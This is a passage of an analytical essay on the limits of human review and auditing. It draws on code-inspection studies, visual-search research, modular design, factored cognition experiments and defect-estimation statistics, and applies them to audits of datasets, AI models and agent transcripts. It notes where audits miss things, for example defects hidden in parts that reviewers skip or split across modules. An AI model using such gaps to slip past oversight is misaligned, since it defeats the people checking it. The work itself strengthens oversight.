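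Attention decrement could make larger reviews find less, because a longer list has more files far from the top. However, Fregnan and colleagues tested only one list length. In the GitHub records, files listed thirtieth had only slightly more later bugs than files listed first, which suggests that position plays a small part in everyday reviewing. Attention decrement is not specific to code, so it should appear wherever people read in a fixed order. Auditors of a dataset can easily counter it by each reading the documents in a different random order. This is harder with a transcript, because later steps may make no sense without earlier ones.

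### Rare defects and long watches

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. In a 2005 study of this low-prevalence effect, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that later studies found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards.

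People may miss rare targets because they become worse at telling them from everything else (lower sensitivity), or because they want more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not measurably change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests the true average shift is smaller.

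A code reviewer's judgment might shift in a similar way. If the last fifty lines that looked slightly odd turned out to be harmless, the reviewer may let the next one pass without checking it.

Mind wandering may also matter. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, and once the researchers took this into account, the T's rarity added little to their predictions. They concluded that mind wandering explains much but not all of the effect of rarity.

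The two findings may be compatible. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts much more when people learn after every search whether they were right, and Dewis and colleagues gave no such feedback. Auditors seldom get prompt feedback either, so their criterion may shift less than in many laboratory studies, and wandering attention may matter relatively more. Caruso and colleagues also note that in some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and start counting borderline cases as targets. An auditor who finds nothing serious for days might likewise start reporting trivial faults.

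Asking people to be more careful may not overcome the effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that helped people find more of the rare targets was inserting short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback. It also produced more false alarms.

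When people watch a display for long periods to catch occasional brief signals, they usually detect fewer as time goes on, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that these signals disappear if the person looks away, while medical images stay in view until the reader moves on. Code, documents and transcripts also stay in view, so the decrement should apply more directly to someone who watches an AI agent at work than to someone who reads the transcript afterwards. Baum's participants spent a median of only 84 minutes on the whole experiment, so we can learn little from it about an auditor who reads all day.

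Reviewers in Baum's experiment found a smaller share of the defects in the large changes than in the small one, but the rarity of defects in the large changes probably doesn't explain this. The small change did have the most defects for its length, one every 10 lines. But of the large changes, A had one every 54 lines and B had one every 23, and reviewers found 35 percent of the defects in each.

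All three changes were unusually full of defects, however, and one participant commented, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad." Reviewers at Cisco found nothing in most of the reviews SmartBear sampled. Breast cancer screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women, and serious defects may be far rarer in the artifacts people audit. Caruso and colleagues found few studies in which targets appeared in less than 1 percent of searches, so an auditor looking for one harmful document in a million is searching for something far rarer than the targets psychologists have tested.

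Experiments with planted defects may therefore overstate how well reviewers would do in an audit. Baum's participants were handicapped because the code was unfamiliar and they could not ask its author questions. But an auditor of a dataset or a trained model will often have the same handicaps and far fewer defects to find.

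## Dividing a review into parts

Step 3 of the argument about AI audits is that reviewers miss problems in large artifacts that they would catch if the code were divided into modules. But there are several ways to divide a review. Suppose a programmer corrects the way an online shop calculates tax and, in the same change, renames a function that ninety files use. The programmer could submit the correction and the renaming separately, which is splitting. Alternatively, one reviewer could check the whole change only for mistakes in the tax rules, while another checks it only for ways to cheat the shop. Each reviewer then has a narrow question, though both may have to read everything.

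Or the shop's programmers may have arranged the program years ago so that everything else relies on a one-line description of what the tax code does, "returns the tax due on an order, in pence". A reviewer can then check the new calculation against that line without opening the code for baskets or invoices. Step 3 needs this last arrangement because it is the only one in which a short description replaces the parts a reviewer hasn't read. But most of the experiments are about splitting.

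### Information hiding

Programmers were already dividing programs into modules by 1972, but they seldom said how to choose the divisions. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compared two ways of dividing one small program. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and sorts all the versions alphabetically. From "time flies fast" it makes "flies fast time" and "fast time flies", so people can look up the line under any of its words.

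The usual division followed the order of the work, with separate modules for reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing, and a fifth to run them in turn. These modules shared tables in memory, so each depended on how the tables stored the text. If a programmer packed the characters differently, every module had to change.

In the other division, each module hid a decision that someone might later want to change. One module stored the lines, and the others could call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line 5, without depending on where or how that character was stored. Changing how characters were packed then affected only that module. Parnas called this principle information hiding.

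Information hiding should also help people who read the program. With the usual division, a reader has to learn something about the other modules to understand the printing module, because parts of the shared tables make sense only to someone who knows how those modules work. Parnas thought hiding the decisions removed this problem, but called this his "subjective judgment". He had used the design successfully in a class project, but reported no measurements of how well people understood either version.

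He also pointed out that the two versions could be identical once translated into machine instructions. The modules exist in the source code, so someone with only the running program might find no trace of them.

Even Parnas's own interface specified something unnecessary, the order in which the shifting module would list its results. The other modules required only that every shift appear once and that its original line be identifiable. Parnas classed this as a design error because it ruled out other ways of writing the module. An unnecessary guarantee also gives reviewers one more thing to check.

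The benefit of hiding decisions grows with the size of the program. A program with 40 parts has 780 pairs of parts that might conflict. If programmers group the parts into eight modules of five, reviewers make 108 comparisons instead of 780. They compare the 10 pairs of parts within each module, 80 in all, and the 28 pairs of modules.

Instead of comparing the other 700 pairs of parts, those in different modules, reviewers compare 28 pairs of interfaces, each standing in for 25 pairs of parts. This is safe only if the interfaces are faithful, meaning that every module does what its interface specifies and no module relies on behavior that the interfaces don't specify. Checking this takes work beyond the 28 comparisons. For example, the old tax code may always have returned whole pence, although its interface didn't require it, and the invoice code may have come to depend on this without anyone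 noticing. If the new calculation returns fractions of a penny, it still satisfies its interface but breaks the invoices, and the conflict is in one of the 700 pairs that nobody compares.

We also can't tell from the count how many more defects people will find, especially if their main problem is too little effort rather than overload.

### Active design reviews

*Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985) described a design review method suited to information hiding. The US Naval Research Laboratory had used it for several years while redeveloping the flight software for the Navy's A-7E aircraft. The design consisted mostly of interface descriptions, which people could review before anyone wrote the code.

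According to Parnas and Weiss, reviewers in a conventional design review received a mass of documents three or four weeks in advance and often read very little of it. The designers then presented the design at a large meeting. Reviewers often had no clear responsibility for any part, and many had to judge matters outside their competence. Anyone who felt intimidated, or had only a vague idea of what to look for, could avoid embarrassment by saying nothing, and the designers could not tell this silence from approval.

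The new procedure began with the documents, in which designers listed the assumptions behind each module, even those a reader could have worked out. For example, one module offered a function that reported whether the system was in a given mode. Its designers assumed that the software could always determine which modes it was in, and that changes of mode were instantaneous. Once these assumptions were written down, even people who couldn't program could challenge them. Reviewers could also compare the list with the function's description. If the list had left out the assumption about instantaneous changes, a reviewer should have asked what the function would report halfway through a change.

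The designers then divided the review by question and chose reviewers to suit each one. The module for the aircraft's devices had 23 submodules, whose interfaces were reviewed separately. The module had four main reviews.

| Review | What the reviewer checked | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Would the assumptions hold for any device likely to replace the present one? | An expert on such devices |
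| B | Did the list include every assumption that other programs would need? | A programmer who had worked with such devices |
| C | Did the assumptions agree with the functions, and were they enough to make the functions possible? | A programmer of flight software |
| D | Could other programs do everything required, efficiently, through the interface alone? | A programmer who had worked with such devices |

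Reviewers for C did not need to know the particular devices, and Parnas and Weiss thought that not knowing them might be an advantage. Presumably someone who knows a device well may fill a gap in the document from memory without noticing.

Next, the designers wrote questions for the reviewers to answer, instead of waiting for them to raise problems as in a conventional review. In review C, the first question about each function was "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer, a reviewer has to find the assumptions, and the designers can check the answer. Parnas and Weiss avoided asking whether such assumptions existed, because a reviewer could say yes without having read anything. Some questions might also ask reviewers to write programs that use the design. People often discover what instructions leave out only when they try to follow them,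 and the same should be true of an interface.

The review began with a short overview of the module. Reviewers then worked through their questions, and met designers alone or in small groups when something was unclear. Afterwards the designers read the answers and questioned the reviewers, who might have to defend what they had written. These discussions continued until both sides understood the issues, even if they still disagreed. A few other people reviewed the design as a whole to catch any problems the questions didn't cover.

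This procedure should help under either of the main explanations for why larger reviews find less, because reviewers have less to hold in mind at once and can't easily hide a lack of effort. Parnas and Weiss wrote that they found "many more errors than we would find in a conventional review", but they gave no counts and did not have another team review the same design conventionally. They had also changed the documents, the choice of reviewers, the questions and the meetings all at once, so even if they had measured an improvement, they couldn't have known which change caused it.

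### Experiments on splitting

Splitting is easier to test, because an experimenter can present the same change whole or in pieces. Many real changes could be split. *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (Barnett, Bird and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool built at Microsoft that sorts the edits in a change into groups. It groups two edits if they are in the same function, if one changes a definition and the other changes a place that uses it, or if both change uses of something that the change defines. In a random sample of 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office, 42 percent contained more than one substantial group.

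Of 20 developers who saw how the tool had divided their own changes, 16 agreed that the groups were independent and complete. The tool would keep a new function together with new calls to it, so a reviewer could still notice arguments in the wrong order. But edits can depend on each other through a file format or a unit of measurement without sharing a name, and the tool could put such edits in different groups. The study did not count the defects people found with or without the tool.

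In a user study by Tao and Kim the same year, eighteen computer science students answered questions about changes that they saw either file by file or in groups of related edits. They scored about 18 percent higher with the groups and took about as long. Most of the questions tested understanding, such as what a change was for or which edits did not fit a pattern. The study used only changes that Tao and Kim's tool had divided correctly. The results therefore show that a good split can help people understand a change, but not that it helps them find more defects.

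Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, counted defects. Their participants, 12 professional developers and 16 postgraduate students, first learned the code of a small arcade game by adding three features to it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files, where the researchers had planted three defects. One part of the change determined how one enemy behaved, and the other moved code that all the enemies used into a shared place. Half the participants received both parts in one pull request, and half received them in separate pull requests.

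| | One pull request (14 people) | Two pull requests (14 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 (48%) | 17 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the p-value for false alarms is below the usual threshold of 0.05. One false alarm came from a reviewer who thought a function was used in only one place, when several other parts of the game also used it. In screen recordings, reviewers with separate pull requests more often opened related files before deciding, and di Biase and colleagues think this is why those reviewers raised fewer false alarms.

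The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the change in the share of defects found, based on the published averages and spreads, runs from a loss of 26 percentage points to a gain of 12. The researchers would have needed nearly 200 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of ten points. Still, changes of this kind are unlikely to produce a large improvement.

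A bigger problem is that the whole change took only about a quarter of an hour to review, which left little for splitting to improve. If splitting works by relieving people who have too much to hold in mind, its benefit should appear in changes of several hundred or several thousand lines. Di Biase and colleagues say that larger or more complex changes might give a different result. We can't tell from this experiment whether splitting has no effect on detection or only has none when the change is already small. The comparison also rests almost entirely on two of the three defects, because only one person found the third.

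The reduction in false alarms is less certain than it looks. The researchers compared six outcomes, including how long people took to find the first and second defects, as well as the answers to a questionnaire. They chose not to adjust for the number of comparisons. The most common adjustment for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008.

Kamalı and colleagues write that pull requests that mix several tasks "significantly impede defect detection". This may be true of large pull requests, but neither experiment showed it. Splitting them may have other advantages. According to *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), which tests whether AI coding agents can sort one large patch into separate changes, mixed changes can add 5 to 200 percent to the error in predicting where defects will occur.

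Reviewers could also use a division to decide what to skip. In *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction*, Baum, Herbold and Schneider (2018) looked for kinds of edits that seldom led to review comments at a German software company. By their estimate, reviewers could have skipped 25 percent of the parts of changes and missed only about 1 percent of the comments. Much of the saving came from simple rules about the form of the code. Some developers opposed the idea of skipping parts. The estimate counts only problems that reviewers had noticed, so it leaves out any defects in the skipped parts that everyone had overlooked. Auditors looking for deliberate defects have another reason for caution, because anyone who knew the rules could hide a defect in the parts that reviewers would skip.

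### Checklists and guided reading

Teams can give reviewers narrow questions without dividing the artifact. The simplest way is a checklist, which Fagan's inspectors used. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) lists several weaknesses of checklists. The questions are often too general to help, such as whether the artifact is correct. Reviewers may not know whether to go through the whole artifact once for each question or read it first and answer the questions afterwards. And because the questions come from past defects, reviewers may overlook new kinds of defects.

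Akinola and Osofisan had 20 final-year students inspect 156 lines of code with 18 planted errors. Ten students had a checklist, and the other ten read as they liked. Akinola and Osofisan reported no significant difference between the groups, but they had first combined each group's ten students into four imaginary teams, which left very few results to compare.

In the individual scores, students without a checklist found an average of 46 percent of the errors, compared with 33 percent for those with one. Chance would produce such a large gap in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The students without a checklist also worked longer, an average of 59 minutes compared with 42, and both groups found between eight and nine errors an hour. Students with a checklist may therefore have found fewer errors because they stopped once they had answered its questions, not because it made them worse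 at finding errors. If so, a checklist could harm an audit by making reviewers feel that they had finished.

Everyone in the checklist group had the same questions, so this didn't test what Parnas and Weiss proposed. Perspective-based reading is closer to their proposal. Each reader takes a role, such as tester or user, and uses the document to make something a person in that role would need, such as a set of tests. This guards against superficial reading in the same way as the questions in review C. But guided reading isn't guaranteed to work better either, as the results for the technique that Dunsmore and colleagues designed for delocalized defects showed.

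### Linked changes and call graphs

Programmers who split a large task usually end up with pieces that depend on one another. In Gerrit, a review tool that many open-source projects use, they can submit these pieces as a chain of changes, each building on the one before. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) examined 401,256 changes in 15 projects. In one project, the chains were mostly automatic. In the other 14, between 5 and 49 percent of changes belonged to a chain. The share was rising in ten projects and falling in four.

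Changes in chains took a median of 2.6 times as long to be accepted as single changes of similar size. The difference was small for most sizes and large only for changes of 1,000 lines or more. Programmers may use chains for their hardest work, so the chains themselves may not have caused the delay. But some of the extra work came from the links between changes, because a revision to one change can force its author to update and retest every change built on it. Belhouchette and colleagues did not measure defects, so we don't know whether the reviewers of these chains found more.

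Reviewers usually see code divided into files, but *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) found that files often separate code a reviewer needs to see together. One of the researchers examined every case in 15 pull requests where one changed function called another, and judged that in 110 of them a reviewer would need to read the called function to understand the caller. In 58 of those 110 cases, the two functions were in different files. The researchers chose pull requests with many connections, so the proportion of related code in a typical request is probably smaller. In a larger sample of 7,490 requests, the median share of changed functions with a call to or from another changed function was 30 percent.

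Gyawali and colleagues built a tool that groups functions by their calls. Each group starts with a changed function that no other changed function calls, and includes the functions it calls, directly or indirectly. Seven developers reviewed one pull request with this tool and one on GitHub. The tool gave them a better overview and let them move between related functions without searching. On GitHub, one participant spent a long time looking for a function and gave up.

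The tool also had a drawback. When several functions call the same one, it appears in several groups, and one participant couldn't tell whether the repetition was in the code or only on the screen. If a part is related to many others, any division that keeps related parts together must either repeat that part, which gives everyone more to read, or leave it out of some groups, so that some reviewers won't see it. The researchers asked participants to make sense of the code rather than find as many problems as possible, and did not measure how well they detected problems.

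None of these experiments shows that dividing code restores detection. They support a weaker version of step 3, in which a good division helps people understand the code and perhaps raise fewer false alarms. They do not test whether faithful interfaces improve detection in large programs, because the pieces in the splitting experiments had no interfaces beyond what the code already contained.

### From approved parts to an approved whole

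Even if division works perfectly for each part, step 5 still requires an auditor to combine the verdicts. Suppose an auditor divides an artifact into 20 parts, each with one defect, and each part goes to a reviewer who has a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the reviewers succeed or fail independently, the chance that nothing slips through is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36 percent. To raise this to 90 percent, each reviewer would need a 99.5 percent chance of finding the defect. With a 59 percent chance, the average share of defects that Baum's participants found in the small change, all 20 reviewers would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts.

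One person who read all 20 parts and had a 95 percent chance of catching each defect would do no better, so the risk doesn't come from dividing the review. The calculation also assumes an artifact with many defects. If only one part in a hundred had a defect, the chance that the 20 reviewers missed any would be about 1 percent. The value of 20 approvals therefore depends on how many defects there were to begin with, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

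False alarms add up in the same way. If each of 20 reviewers has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a sound part, a flawless artifact will get through without an objection only 36 percent of the time. The auditor must then investigate the objections or start ignoring them, which is dangerous. If splitting a review does reduce false alarms, the reduction may matter more in a large audit than in the small reviews where di Biase and colleagues observed it.

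But reviewers may have no chance of finding a delocalized defect if the division puts its pieces in different parts, as it could with the seconds and milliseconds in the session program. More reviewers or more time for each part wouldn't change this. Even stating the units in the interfaces helps only if someone compares the interfaces.

Some faults aren't in any single part or pair of parts. Suppose a payment must finish within one second, but it goes through 20 steps in turn that each take a tenth of a second. Every reviewer can truthfully report that their step is fast, but the payment takes two seconds. To find this, someone must know the limit for the whole payment and add up the times. Each interface could state how long its step takes, but only if the designers realised in advance that time mattered. The same difficulty arises with any harm that builds up from small, acceptable amounts.

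Approval of every part supports approval of the whole only if reviewers have also checked how the parts connect. They need to know that each part does what its interface specifies and that other parts rely only on what is specified. Someone must also check that the whole will do what it should if every part meets its specification. Parnas and Weiss made some of these checks in reviews B and D, which compared the interface with what other programs needed, and they still asked a few people to review everything.

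The approvals must also apply to the same version of the artifact. In the Gerrit projects, about a third of the changes in chains ended up building on a different version of the code than they started with. A reviewer who approved such a change early may have been right at the time, but the code it depended on later changed.

### Summarising books and judging arguments in pieces

AI researchers have tried dividing work that has no designed modules. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) trained a language model to summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step by comparing a summary with the text it condensed, without reading the book. The researchers fixed the division in advance and began training with the shortest passages. They described the method as a form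 of iterated amplification, in which people supervise a task too large for them by dividing it into smaller tasks that AI systems help with. They concluded that this was a realistic approach to a difficult, large-scale task.

A summary works like an interface in a program, because it is all that readers at the next level see of the passage. But the designer of an interface knows roughly what the other modules will need, whereas someone summarising chapter 2 of a detective novel may not know that a character's left-handedness will identify the murderer in chapter 30. Even a good summary of the chapter may leave that detail out, and then nobody at a higher level can recover it.

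Success at summarising books is weak evidence that the same method would find defects, because a summary can omit most details and still succeed, while an audit can fail by missing one. The method might work better if those who summarised each part knew what to look for. For example, an auditor could ask them to list every unit of measurement in a passage, though this would help only with defects that someone has anticipated.

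Ought (2020), an AI alignment research non-profit, ran a test that was closer to an audit. It wanted to know when a group of people can do complex thinking if each person sees only a small part of the problem, an idea it called factored cognition. Researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and asked each participant to judge one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Owain Evans (2020) explained in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that the experiments used only human participants. The aim was to learn whether methods such as iterated amplification could work.

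When people judged a claim with no supporting argument, they did no better than chance. With one or two levels of argument, judgments of single steps did better and exposed some of the false claims. The baseline is weak, since a person judging a bare claim about a review they haven't read has almost no evidence. Ought called its analysis exploratory and warned of limitations in its methods. Still, the experiment shows that people can sometimes catch a bad argument when none of them has seen all of it, as long as at least one step looks wrong by itself.

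A false argument doesn't have to contain such a step. Suppose a critic calls a comedy "a riot". One judge confirms that the review uses these words, another agrees that riots are violent, and a third agrees that if the film is a riot and riots are violent, the film is violent. Each step looks acceptable, but "riot" changes meaning between them, which is the same kind of error as the clash between seconds and milliseconds.

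A commenter on Evans's post later asked what had happened to this research and what that implied for schemes based on factored cognition. GreaterWrong, a site that republishes posts from the forum LessWrong, lists Ought's work, including a July 2020 post on solving maths problems by relay and an April 2022 post in favour of supervising an AI system's process rather than its outcomes.

A judge who sees only one step of an argument can't go back and check it against earlier steps. Someone who reads the whole argument also has to take it one step at a time, which could be offered as a defence of factored cognition. But when that reader reaches the word "violent", they can remember how the critic used "riot" and go back to check.

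## Estimating what a review missed

An auditor's verdict depends on the defects the reviewers missed as well as those they found. A list of 25 defects is reassuring if the artifact contained 26 but alarming if it contained 100. As with the defect counts at Cisco, the auditor can't tell which is true from the length of the list alone. To estimate how many defects remain, auditors can read a random sample, compare what different reviewers found, or plant defects and count how many the reviewers catch.

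### Reading a random sample

Suppose an auditor picks *n* items at random from a large collection, reads them all and finds no defects. If a share *p* of the collection is defective, each item has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, and the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a sample this clean would turn up only 5 percent of the time:

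(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor checks a sample of 3,000 items and finds no defects, they can be 95 percent confident that no more than about one item in a thousand is defective. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one item in a thousand is defective, a sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one defective item, while a sample of 1,000 has only a 63 percent chance.

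In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A series of about 25 operations with no such injury would give the 12% bound.

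Eypasch and colleagues point out that a high bound from a small sample doesn't mean the true rate is high. If an auditor reads 30 documents from one source and 3,000 from another and finds nothing wrong in either, the bounds are 10 percent and 0.1 percent. Treating these bounds as estimates would make the first source look a hundred times worse, when the only difference is that the auditor read fewer of its documents. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the likely rate instead.

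The rule of three helps estimate how common a defect could be, but it is nearly useless for determining whether a collection contains even one. If a random sample of 3,000 items from a collection of ten million has no defects, the rule gives an upper bound of one in a thousand, or 10,000 items, so the collection could still contain thousands of defects. If the only defect is a single harmful document, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.03 percent chance of including it. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to read 95 percent of the collection, or 9.5 million items.

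The derivation also assumes that readers recognise every defective item they see. If they recognise only 60 percent, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 5/*n*. It further assumes that readers can judge each item separately. When a defect is a clash between two items, a random tenth of the collection will include both only about 1 percent of the time.

### Comparing what reviewers found

To estimate how many deer live in a forest, biologists can catch some, mark them, let them go, and later catch a second batch. If half the deer in the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half the population. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two reviewers who read the same artifact separately. The defects that the first reviewer found are the marked deer, and

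total defects ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's defects. If the second reviewer also found half of all the defects, there are 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 in total. Together they found 25 distinct defects, so they missed 5.

Eick and colleagues introduced capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992. They didn't know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. This is a weak test, since a defect nobody noticed would affect neither the estimate nor the inspectors' impressions.

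The formula assumes that all defects are equally easy to find. Suppose an artifact has 20 easy defects and 20 hard ones, and each of two reviewers has a 90 percent chance of finding each easy defect and a 10 percent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each reviewer will find 18 easy defects and 2 hard ones. About 16 defects will be on both lists, so the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25. The reviewers will have found 24 different defects between them and will conclude that one remains, when there are 16. The review looks almost complete because the lists overlap so much, but nearly all the defects on both lists are easy ones.

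Briand, El-Emam and colleagues measured how large this error is in practice in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). They used experiments at NASA in which six to eight professionals had each read a requirements document with 15 to 29 known defects. They combined the individual lists in every possible way to create about 700 imaginary teams of two to six reviewers, then compared the estimates for each team with the true number of defects. The table shows how far the median estimate fell short for three of the estimators they tested.

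| What the estimator allows for | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| No differences between reviewers or defects | 36% too low | 28% too low |
| Some reviewers are better than others | 45% too low | 34% too low |
| Some defects are harder than others (the "jackknife") | 52% too low | 28% too low |

The two-reviewer formula above belongs with the second row. Other estimators were closer on average but sometimes far off, and one estimate from three reviewers was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues advised against relying on capture-recapture with fewer than four reviewers, and recommended the jackknife estimator for four or more.

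Scaling the estimates up can correct their average without making individual estimates reliable, which is a problem for an auditor, who usually has only one artifact to judge. If estimates are usually 45 percent too low, scaling them up means multiplying each one by 1.8. Briand and colleagues tried this, calculating each document's correction from the other documents. Estimates that had been far too low were still too low, while those that had been about right became much too high.

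*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, found that estimates were also too low when people looked for spelling and grammar mistakes in ordinary text. The estimates were closer when the mistakes that many readers had found were separated from those that few had found, with an estimate made for each group. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reported that a decade of such studies had mostly recommended the jackknife, and noted a need for experience of using the method in practice.

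Capture-recapture also requires reviewers to work independently. If they discuss the artifact while reading it, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if one looks only for security problems and the other only for slow code, because their lists will hardly overlap, and if there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero.

Auditors could also ask reviewers what share of the defects they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of such guesses was zero. Reviewers therefore guessed too high about as often as too low, but a single guess could still be far off.

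### Planting defects

Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a different method in 1972. As *Software Quality* describes it, one member of a test team plants known defects, or seeds, in a program, and the others look for defects without knowing which were planted. Suppose they find 15 of 20 seeds and 30 real defects. If they found 75 percent of the real defects too, the program had 40 and 10 remain.

Even if the seeds perfectly represent the real defects, this estimate is rough. A team that catches 15 of 20 seeds and finds 30 real defects could plausibly have a true detection rate from 51 to 91 percent, which would leave between 3 and 29 real defects unfound. Planting more seeds narrows this range but doesn't correct the estimate if the seeds are unlike the real defects. If the team catches 75 percent of the seeds but only 40 percent of the real defects, the 30 it found came from a total of 75, and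 45 remain instead of the estimated 10.

Researchers disagree about whether seeded defects are easier or harder to find than real ones. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and others that seeded defects are much easier to find. Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while faults generated by automatically altering the code were similar to real ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes a test on 17 programs that different programmers had written to do the same job. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long each version ran before failing. Seeded and real errors were about equally hard to expose overall, but both ranged from very easy to very hard. Occasionally, a seeded error corrected a real one.

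Andrews and the 17-program experiment both measured detection by running programs rather than reading them. A wrong sign in a formula may make a program fail at once but be easy for a reader to overlook, so an auditor can't assume that seeds suitable for testing are also suitable for review. Seeds are least trustworthy as stand-ins for deliberate defects, because someone hiding a defect will try to make it unlike anything reviewers have practised on, and an auditor who knew how to imitate it would already know what to look for.

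Seeds can also affect the reviewers. People seem to miss fewer targets when targets are common, so a team may catch a larger share of defects in an artifact with many seeds than in its usual work. The estimate for that artifact could still be sound, because the reviewers would be more alert to real defects too, but the auditor shouldn't apply the 75 percent to artifacts without seeds.

Still, seeding works with a single reviewer, and it can expose failures that capture-recapture misses. If two reviewers both miss every clash of units, their lists may agree closely, but a few seeded clashes would show that they overlook this kind of defect. Seeding can also be used to estimate how often readers recognize a defect when they see one, whereas the rule of three assumes they always do. If readers catch 60 percent of realistic seeds and find no real defects in a random sample of 3,000 documents,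 the upper bound on the defect rate is about one in 600 instead of one in 1,000.

### What extra reviewers add

If every reviewer independently has a chance *p* of finding each defect, then *t* reviewers together should find a share of

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

With *p* at 30 percent, one reviewer finds 30 percent of the defects, two find 51 percent and four find 76 percent. Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* that under this formula each new reviewer adds less than the one before but always adds something.

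In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) tested whether this happens on a working project. Developers at Lucent were writing a compiler for the company's telephone-switch programmers. Over 18 months, the researchers controlled how the developers carried out 88 inspections of new code, in units averaging about 300 lines. For each unit, they randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect the code and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers. They also drew the reviewers at random, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. In some of the two-team inspections, the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

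Porter and colleagues concluded that, except when there was only one reviewer, neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams had a significant effect on defect detection. Lone reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines than teams of two or four, and the researchers dropped that arrangement after seven inspections. Teams of four took more hours of work than teams of two but found no more defects. Two teams of two did no better than one team of four or one team of two.

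Repetition by the third and fourth reviewers doesn't explain this, because the median overlap between reviewers' lists was zero. Reviewers who find different defects should find more of them together. The lack of overlap was also part of the reason Porter and colleagues had to abandon capture-recapture.

The meetings may be part of the explanation. Before each meeting, reviewers in teams of four found as many defects per person as those in teams of two, so they don't seem to have left the work to one another. But the larger teams rejected a larger share of the issues their members had raised. Most of the rejected issues were probably false alarms, since only 13 percent of all issues brought to meetings turned out to be true defects, though Porter and colleagues suspected that some were real.

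The experiment may also have been too insensitive to detect the benefit. Only 13 inspections had a team of four, and the researchers knew how many defects each team found but not how many the code contained. To estimate how many inspections they needed, they simulated the experiment, assuming 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines and reviewers who would find at least 20 percent of them. In the real inspections, teams found a median of 12 defects per thousand lines, near the bottom of the range those assumptions imply. That is about four defects in a 300-line unit, and differences between teams are harder to detect with so few.

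In a further analysis, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997), the same researchers allowed for differences in the code and the reviewers. Team size still made no significant difference. The size of the code, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation in the number of defects found. Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that the number and arrangement of teams explained only 3 percent. The choice of reviewers may therefore matter more than the number of reviewers.

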